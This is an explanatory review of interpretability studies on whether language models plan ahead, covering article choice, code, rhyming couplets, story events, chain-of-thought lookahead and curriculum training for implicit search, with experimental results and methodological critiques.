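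They first trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, to separate words that take "a" from words that take "an". The training set included only words whose spelling agrees with their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique". It classified all 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When they removed the single direction the classifier relied on, a new classifier did no better than chance. The embeddings thus seem to encode the distinction along one line, with vowel sounds towards one end and consonant sounds towards the other.

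To check whether models use this direction, Kim and Lee adapted the wug test, a 1958 experiment in which English speakers formed plurals of invented words such as "wug". They gave an unused token an artificial embedding, put it in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [token]", and asked the models to translate the sentence into English. Across 500 artificial words, moving the embedding along the sound direction shifted the models from "a" to "an". The models preferred "a" at one end more strongly than "an" at the other, which again fits the idea that "a" is the default.

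This is strong evidence against the stored-phrase explanation as a general account, because a model cannot have memorised the article for a newly invented word. But the prompt contained the word, so the model only had to anticipate copying it.

In ordinary text, the model has to anticipate a word that may not be in the prompt. Kim and Lee tested this with 100,000 Wikipedia examples per model, half with each article. They trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the state from which the model predicts the word after it. In the late layers, the map's five most likely words included the word that actually followed the article about 90 per cent of the time. The map did much worse at random positions in the text. Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model's top choices for both the article and the word after it were correct, so these figures apply only to predictable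 words.

Finally, they ran the map in reverse to find the sound direction in the hidden state before the article, and shifted that state towards the value typical of the other article. At the best layer for each model, this flipped 84 to 90 per cent of choices. The method also flipped 86 per cent in a 70B Llama model, 75 per cent in a French model choosing between "le"/"la" and "l'", and 66 per cent in an Italian model choosing between "un" and "uno".

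These experiments explain how a coming word's sound could determine the article, but they don't fully test Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Kim and Lee changed the sound of the forecast word and counted articles, but did not report whether the model then wrote a different noun. The flips also occurred in the last few layers, where the network is already settling its scores for "a" and "an", so the intervention may partly work by changing those scores directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

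### Planning and improvisation in code

Articles and verbs limit the test to a gap of a word or so. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, devised a procedure for a gap of any length. It sorts features into those that plan for a later token and those that only improvise, meaning that they help produce the token when its turn comes. A planning feature has to pass two tests:

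- Future-token encoding: the later token is among those whose probability the feature raises most.
- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

A feature that passes the first test but affects the output only just before the later token counts as improvisation. The Texas sentence would fail the second test, since suppressing the "Austin" feature should not change the word "is".

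In a model with 26 layers and about 16,000 features per layer, checking every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million trials. The procedure therefore starts with the 20,000 to 30,000 features that best account for the next token, keeps those that point to some later token, and suppresses them in groups. For groups that pass, it works backwards to find the earliest position where the plan has an effect. The result is inconclusive if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be copying, or if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

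Nainani and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 without either label. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the second element has index 1, and the model wrote:

`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

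Features for the later "1" were already active while the model was predicting the comma after "marks". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The shortened program sorted by the first element and failed its test.

The comma plays the same role here as "an" does before "accountant", but the evidence is weaker. Suppressing a feature could change the comma for an unrelated reason, and the "1" may then disappear just because the program continues differently. The procedure has no equivalent of Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect control. Nainani and colleagues also found features that passed both tests even though only one of the ten tokens those features raised most seemed related to the problem.

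The researchers compared the instruction-tuned model they studied, which had been further trained to follow requests, with the base model from before that training. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It often planned too, but for the wrong token or for several at once. Asked for a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), it had active features for the "2" in the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one.

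## Where a rhyme is decided

In a rhyming couplet, a model could plan a word most of a line before writing it. The second line has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. The model could choose that word before starting the line and write towards it. It could also start the line without choosing an ending, then attend to the first line when it reaches the end and pick a word that rhymes and fits. Because both methods can produce the same couplet, researchers look for the planning site, the token position and layer where changing the hidden state changes the rhyme.

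### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses a rhyme. They expected the model to improvise, choosing the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

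The researchers traced "rabbit" back through the network with a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features that could each contribute to several later layers. Features at the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, and these activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features were active on the line break, which is its own token, before the model had written any of the second line. They strengthened features at the end of that line that made "rabbit" more likely.

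To find where the choice could still change, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at one token at a time and added a feature for "green" from another poem. The intervention affected the last word only at the line break.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. At "like", the "rabbit" features strengthened other features that lead to comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model rewrite the line, it produced "His hunger was a powerful habit", an example that Maar and colleagues quote. A representation at the line break therefore caused both the rhyme and a line that suits it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

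Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme, and the model adapted the rest of the line to fit the new ending.

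The 70 per cent measures how often the model followed a plan that the researchers supplied, not how often it plans unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. They describe their examples as success cases, since their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model and the transcoder are both proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment and have had to look for the same behaviour in open models.

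### Looking back at the first line

Even a small model can find a rhyme at the last moment. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for words that rhyme with a given word. To find which attention heads were responsible (each layer has several, which can attend to different positions), they copied each head's output from a prompt about one word, such as "track", into a prompt about another, such as "clean". One head in layer 12 moved the model 0.48 of the way from one answer to the other, compared with 0.19 for the next best head and 0.002 on average. When the model has to answer, this head attends to the given word and copies information about its sound.

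Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of its endings at least matched the vowel. Its features suggest that it usually starts the line with little planning. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of the line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sounds to match. If the first line ends in "stayed", for example, those features represent the vowel and the final "d", and the model ends its own line with "laid".

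To test this account, the researchers strengthened the end-is-near features at the start of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the larger models had originally rhymed correctly, suppressing the features cut their rate of rhyming to below 20 per cent.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested for planning. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning, because a representation at the end of the first line determines a word at the end of the second.

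They found little backward planning. They took the lines that models had written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so the words written under steering had not made the new rhyme more likely. Those words did differ from the ones written without steering, and in the 8B and 14B models they differed more than random sampling would explain.

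In a few couplets, there was planning over a shorter distance. Before writing "in the night", the 14B model sometimes had a feature active for "night". When the researchers boosted such features in children's stories, the model produced continuations such as "She saw a cat in the night". But only about 10 per cent of the 14B model's continuations contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit.

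### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested rhymes with the method they used for articles. They chose ten groups of rhyming words and wrote 105 first lines for each with Claude's help. They then steered from one rhyme group towards another, at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In nearly all of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

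Maar and colleagues take the success of changing the hidden state at the first line's last word as evidence of forward planning. A simpler explanation is that the model looks back at that word only when it generates the rhyme. The hidden state there encodes which word ended the line, so changing it is much like editing the prompt to end the line with a different word. The rhyme would then change even if the model had not planned ahead.

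Their better evidence comes from testing the words that lead up to the rhyme. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the first line, and had the model fill in the ending. If the model had written towards the rhyme, the remaining words should favour it even with nothing left to rhyme with. In every model, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance. Lines written under steering towards a new rhyme favoured that rhyme about as strongly. For instance, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

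Subject matter could explain part of this. First lines that end in "night" or "bright" are often about darkness or stars, so a second line on the same subject may end in a similar word even if the model didn't plan the rhyme. The steering vectors could also encode some of that subject matter.

This result seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's, but they kept the first line and continued steering while the model filled in the last word. The model therefore had a strong signal for the new rhyme whichever line it was completing, and wording that suited the rhyme slightly better could add little. Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the line's own wording, which makes a weak preference in that wording easier to detect. Models may shape their lines a little towards a rhyme and still depend mainly on the first line when producing the last word.

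Maar and colleagues had less success steering towards a particular word. They tried to make models end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features stood for specific words, whereas most of the evidence from open models concerns a sound that many words share.

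### When the rhyme moves to the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares the information models represent at the line break with the information they use. It covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency. In couplets, the probes did far better. In the larger models, they were also more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line, so the information was not simply building up as the rhyme approached. In Gemma-3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, it was clear in the largest model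 but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied hidden states from one run into the other and counted how often the second line used the other rhyme. The table gives the results for some of the models when they replaced the states in all layers at once, with 100 lines in each condition.

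| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the rhyme at the line break. The largest Qwen and Llama models also had this information there, but replacing it made almost no difference. It may be there just because the line break attends to the word before it, even if no later step uses it. With a probe alone, all three models would have seemed to plan the rhyme.

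Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the position controlling the rhyme changes partway through the model's 62 layers. In the early layers, replacing the state at the last word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and replacing the state at the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines took the other rhyme. Apparently the model copies the rhyme information to the line break at about this depth and reads it from there, so a later change at the last word has no effect. The 63 per cent is a rough estimate because it comes from five pairs of lines, which ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

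Ma and Rui traced the copying to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head had no effect. They then changed only the last word's state, recorded the top five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and patched those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes, which was about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire state at layer 33. Patching randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

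The model can rhyme without attending to the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to parts of the first line in the same model. It still rhymed well when they blocked only the last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both. In Ma and Rui's experiment, the two positions held conflicting rhymes, and the model usually followed the line break.

Ma and Rui's prompts included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they counted only the rhymes. Their experiment therefore locates the information that determines the rhyme but doesn't test whether the model words the line to suit that rhyme. Maar and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they steered Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the line break, the wording shifted towards the new rhyme about as much as when they steered at the last word.

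They also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no such activity on line breaks. These observations involve no steering, so they can't be a side effect of pushing the model into an unusual state.

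### The line break in small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported that Haiku's planning site also existed in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The corrected version of July 2026 withdraws that part of the claim. Steering had worked at only one position, the last token of the prompt, and changing the line break did not affect the rhyme.

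In one example, the prompt was a four-line poem without its last word. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth stopped after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.457. Doing it at any earlier token, including the line breaks, left the probability at about one in 20 million. This is consistent with the model selecting the rhyme just before writing it, rather than planning it earlier.

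A prompt like this leaves the model no line to plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break before the fourth line and steered at that position while the model wrote the whole line. With one set of Gemma features, the injected word appeared at the start of 703 out of 720 lines, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still rhymes with "about". Steering did not reliably redirect the rhyme in any of the models, which produced 8,640 lines in total.

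The choice of features could explain this failure. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin had no such tool for these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output directly favours a certain word. Injecting one of those might make the model write the word immediately, even if it also stored a plan in some other form.

Jacopin therefore ran a test that doesn't require finding features. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. At the line break that followed, it replaced Gemma's entire hidden state, in every layer, with the state from the other poem. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 per cent. Ma and Rui's results for the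 smaller Gemma-3 models agree, so the evidence that small models don't use the line break no longer depends on finding the right features.

Jacopin also makes a broader claim, called "prolepsis", that models commit to a choice in their early layers and no later layer corrects it. Part of the evidence comes from factual questions. When Jacopin replaced the hidden states for a question's subject in Llama 3.2 1B, 22.5 per cent of the predictions changed if the replacement was made in the first four layers, and none changed if it was made in the last four. But a late replacement would also have no effect if the model had already copied the information to another position, as Gemma-3-27B does with its rhymes. The result shows that these hidden states no longer affect the prediction by the last layers, but it doesn't show that the model can't change its answer. Jacopin acknowledges that the apparent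 irreversibility may be a general property of transformers.

### Why steering failed in one study and worked in another

Before turning to transcoder features, Jacopin tried six other ways to redirect Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, and none produced the target word. One added the difference between two rhyme groups' averages, much as Maar and colleagues did, and failed in all 2,520 trials. On a factual question, the same technique changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3 per cent.

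The two studies steered at different points and defined success differently. Jacopin steered at the last token of the prompt, just before the missing word, while Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, before any of the second line was written. Jacopin counted a success only if one chosen word became the model's top prediction, but Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the right rhyme. When Maar and colleagues aimed for a specific word, their results were much weaker too.

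Jacopin also suggests that the failed methods didn't work because they added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. This explanation is less convincing for the steering vector, which already subtracts the average for the old rhyme, and unlikely for another of the six methods, which replaced the entire hidden state.

Jacopin later repeated Maar and colleagues' steering at a fixed layer about four-fifths of the way up the network. Steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60 to 30 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B, but raised it by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Maar and colleagues had searched for the best layer in each model, which was usually a low one when they steered at the last word. Jacopin also found that the steering vectors differed greatly in length, from 4 in a 1B Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying each by 1.5 therefore steers some models much more strongly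 than others, so the sizes of their responses are hard to compare.

### What could explain the remaining disagreement

Scale probably explains some of the difference between Haiku and the smallest open models. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Jacopin estimates that it is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models in the September study. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

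Something about the Gemma models' design or training must also matter, but nobody has identified it. One candidate is tokenization, since Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But Maar and colleagues found much the same split between models, and the example first lines in their paper don't end with a comma.

Methods based on features can also miss a plan. Jacopin's transcoders had between about 0.4 and 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku. In one Qwen model, steering raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold with one injected feature and 33,860-fold when that feature was replaced with another, though the probability still stayed below 1 per cent. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, which may have weakened their steering. Activation patching avoids this problem, so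 its negative results deserve more weight.

The studies also used different prompts, which matters because researchers have little chance of finding a plan in a model that rarely rhymes. Jacopin used base models, and Gemma 2 2B rhymed only when the prompt included other rhyming lines, which raised its rate from zero to 78 per cent. Hanna and Ameisen told instruction-tuned models to write only the next line of a couplet. Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved both rhyming and their measures of planning.

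Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. If an early hidden state only has to affect a later rhyme, nearly every model that can rhyme plans, including one that just looks back at the first line. If the model must also move the rhyme information forward before it starts the new line, the open models that qualify are Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. If it must choose a particular word and build the line around it, the clearest case is still Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the roughly half of its poems where Lindsey and colleagues could find the word.

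## How far ahead models look in stories, search problems and written reasoning

To find a planned rhyme, researchers have to know which word to look for and where it should appear, but stories, search problems and written reasoning rarely have such a predictable target. For these, researchers usually measure lookahead by its horizon, the distance at which a model's hidden states stop carrying information about what it will write. Even a long horizon doesn't show that the model uses this information.

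### Two ways to measure a horizon

One method is to train a probe to predict the token k places ahead from a single hidden state, and to increase k until the probe does no better than a baseline. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of prediction several tokens ahead in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, a single hidden state predicted the model's later tokens with more than 48 per cent accuracy.

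A probe's accuracy at predicting later words means little without a baseline, because always guessing "the" will sometimes be right at any distance. At eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes only matched a guess based on word frequency. A stricter baseline also uses the text so far, which may be enough to predict a later word.

The other method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

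I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B each take one of two equally likely values, their mutual information is 1 bit when they always match and zero when they are independent. Estimating it means counting how often each pair occurs, which is impossible with raw hidden states because almost no two are the same.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) first compress the hidden states. An encoder network turns each block of hidden states into one vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a limited codebook. The entry's number is the block's code. The encoder is trained with a decoder that reconstructs the original states from the entry, so it learns to preserve the main differences between blocks.

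The researchers compress nearly everything the model has computed over the opening of a text into one code, and the final-layer hidden state at each later position into another. They count pairs of these codes over many texts to calculate the mutual information at each distance. Its absolute value depends on the codebook size and on what the compression discards, so they divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and compare only within experiments.

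### A short horizon and a longer one

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models, with the design of GPT-3 Small, on different kinds of text, including sentences of 16 to 67 tokens generated by an artificial grammar. In these sentences, the opening shared the most information with the model's state for the next token, and only about a fifth as much with its state ten tokens later. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

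In the path-finding task, the prompt described a graph, as in the path-star task, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The path had four nodes in the short version and six in the long one. By contrast, information about upcoming nodes did not decline steadily along the path. In the short version, the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. A search that works backwards from the goal would also find the second node before the first. Models trained only to predict the next token showed this pattern too, so ordinary training can teach a model to look further ahead when the task requires it.

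The two horizons are hard to compare directly. In the grammar, later tokens depend on choices the model hasn't sampled yet, so there is less to know in advance, while the graph narrows the answer to a few paths from the start. Later hidden states can also attend to the prompt directly, so they may share information with earlier states even if the model prepared nothing in those earlier states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

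They also used their path-finding task to look for branch awareness, meaning information about valid continuations that the model does not write. Each graph had two valid paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For problems the model solved, they divided the amount of information in the prompt's code about the unused valid path by the amount about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the model retained more about the unused valid path than about the decoy.

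| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models evidently distinguished the unused valid path from the decoy, though only slightly when the paths were long. They may have compared both valid paths before choosing one. But a model that searched backwards from the goal would mark the nodes on both paths too, and could then take whichever valid step had the stronger signal without comparing the paths.

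### Does a decodable answer amount to a plan?

Some researchers treat information about the future as planning in its own right. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small probes to predict six attributes of the coming answer:

- its length
- its number of reasoning steps
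- which animal it would introduce into a story
- which multiple-choice option it would pick after an explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The probes did better than chance on the four attributes with fixed categories. In instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their predictions of length and step count also correlated strongly with the true values. The probes still worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. They predicted the length of answers much more accurately than the models did when asked. For the animal and correctness, the probes' accuracy started high, dipped in the middle of the answer and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of an answer as soon as they have read the prompt, then write more locally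 until the end approaches.

A simpler explanation is that the probes predicted the answer's attributes from the question. The models always wrote their most likely token, so the prompt determined the answer and all its attributes. A request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a date, and a model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure disease than a common one. A probe can learn such regularities from hidden states that represent only the question, so above-chance accuracy doesn't rule out this explanation. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they decoded influences the answer.

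Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 openings of children's stories and kept the cases in which the model chose one of its four most common animals. Their probes worked about as well on Llama-3 8B as the original ones had, and less well on several Qwen-3 models. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states from every layer at the end of the first prompt into the second. The model switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and changed its animal at all in fewer than 30 per cent.

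They also argue that the wording before the animal shows little sign of planning. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "a small, curious cat" would have fitted just as well. Backward planning is unnecessary here because the context doesn't have to suit a particular animal.

The patching experiment doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere in the network. It changed only one position, and the model could still attend to the original story opening. The patch also had an effect more often in Llama-3 8B, which both teams tested, than in the other models. But the patch replaced the same position the probes had read, so the information they found there seldom determined the animal. By contrast, the same kind of patch at a line break redirected two-thirds of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes.

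Sion's framework separates the content of a hidden state (information about a possible future) from processing (constructing or updating that information) and guidance (its effect on what the model does). Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Sion lists four kinds of experiment and the strongest claim that a positive result from each would support.

| Experiment | What a positive result supports |
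|---|---|
| Change an option the model does not take, keeping its choice and as much else as possible the same | The signal tracks that option |
| Compare the probe with predictors that have only the prompt, the chosen action or similar clues | Those simpler predictors do not explain the signal |
| Change how much search a problem needs and measure how the hidden states change | The changes are compatible with a particular kind of computation |
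| Alter the representation of a possible future and observe the behaviour | The representation contributes to the choice, if the intervention was selective |

By this standard, Dong and colleagues have weak evidence about content, because they compared their probes with chance rather than with a predictor given only the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen's patching belongs in the last row.

### How far ahead a chain of thought extends

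If a model planned a whole solution before writing its reasoning, its early hidden states should contain the final answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer there with a probe called Tele-Lens. The probe passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, so it can predict any token in the vocabulary. They used it on 12 tasks to predict the final answer and the next eight tokens, and adapted it to predict the length of the reasoning.

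They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The trained model reasoned more directly, using about a tenth as many characters, so they treat its horizon as an upper bound.

In the parity task, models worked out whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence by counting through the digits in writing. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so a model that looked ahead could have finished the count early. Just after the smaller model had dealt with the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The sharp rise shows that the probe can find the answer once the model has computed it, which makes the earlier failures more informative.

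In parity tasks, one uncounted digit can reverse the answer, so partial lookahead is useless. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe often found a signal of the final answer within the first few tokens. On almost every task, though, this early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave when made to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a rough gist that comes from pattern matching. It also does not show that the answer has stopped changing.

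The signal does help identify questions that need no reasoning. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer directly whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2 per cent of common-sense questions and on none of the parity problems, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

The probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. Accuracy held up over longer distances on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern and later tokens are easy to predict without a plan.

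Early hidden states also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but the probe needed only the length of the input, since longer sequences take longer to count. The prediction failed when the model had to determine whether two points in a graph were connected, a task where the length of the reasoning depended on the path between them. Input length may also explain part of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting the number of reasoning steps, since longer mathematics problems often need more steps.

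### Lookahead in stories

A story's plot might be settled long before its wording, so *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ahead models look in events instead of tokens. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of the three human annotators agreed with 91.9 per cent of its choices of event.

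At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. The researchers scored them by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. They compared these scores with those of a constant guess and of predictors trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computed from the same stretch of story.

| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over a constant guess | Gain over the better text predictor | Events ahead with an unbroken gain over a constant guess |
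|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 | 4 |

The hidden states beat a constant guess at least four events ahead in every model, but they reliably beat both text predictors only one event ahead. A reader can also predict some later events from the text, such as a scene between two friends who have quarrelled. Events were about 344 characters apart on average, so the information that the text predictors missed concerned roughly the next few sentences. A better text predictor might reduce the hidden states' advantage.

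Jung and colleagues then tried to steer the stories. They took the direction that the probe used to predict a change between characters and added it to OLMo's hidden states at every token. At one strength, adding the direction raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At double that strength, the effects were 26 and 33 points, but 7 of 100 stories written with the direction added contained no main events. Steering also changed how often the other kinds of event occurred.

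The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's probes scored highest. Strong steering in either direction reduced the number of events between characters, and much of the text became incoherent. Even in OLMo, the steering was applied throughout the story, so it doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next event.

### Training models to search further ahead

These horizons describe what models do after their usual training. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) investigated how far training could extend them. Their models had to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning.

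In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model must prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother, starting from the fact that Bob is Alice's father. Bob's mother is Carol, Carol's father is David and David's mother is Eve. The prompt also mentions Bob's father, George, and George's mother, Helen. To determine that the next step is Carol and not George, the model must follow the family tree three steps from Bob. Huang and colleagues call this number the problem's lookahead, but "search depth" is clearer here because the number describes the problem rather than a hidden state. If only one next step is possible, the search depth is 1, however far away the goal is.

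One training curriculum began with shallow search problems and moved on to deeper ones each time accuracy reached 98 per cent. It also gradually increased the number of invented words in the problems. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98 per cent accuracy on problems with search depths of up to 256 with this curriculum, but levelled off at about 45 per cent without it. In the deepest problems only two chains lead away from the start, so guessing between them would be right about half the time.

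The curriculum addresses a problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in the path-star task, where a nearly correct search earns no more reward than a useless one. A model that can already search eight steps needs only a small improvement to search nine. This benefit disappeared when the depth increased too quickly. Training stalled at a depth of 128 when the maximum rose by 64 at each stage, but reached 256 when it rose by 8. The models were also trained to predict only one step per problem, so they could not use the shortcut for predicting later steps that undermines training on whole paths.

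Progress slowed as training continued. Huang and colleagues fitted the depth L that a model had reached after an amount of computation C to a curve with a ceiling:

L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

C₀ and k set how quickly the curve rises. The fitted ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen3-0.6B had a ceiling of 324. The same Qwen model trained from random weights had a ceiling of only about 120, so the curriculum seems to build on something learned in ordinary pretraining.

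The evidence for a ceiling is strongest for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. It reached a depth of 75, and the last five steps took about 42 per cent of its training computation. When fitted to the first 70 per cent of its stages, a curve with a ceiling predicted the rest with an error 24 times smaller than that of a curve without one. For Qwen3-0.6B the error was only 1.4 times smaller, and the largest Pythia model stopped at a depth of 133, well below its estimated limit. Each ceiling depends on this training method as well as the model, so a better curriculum might raise it.

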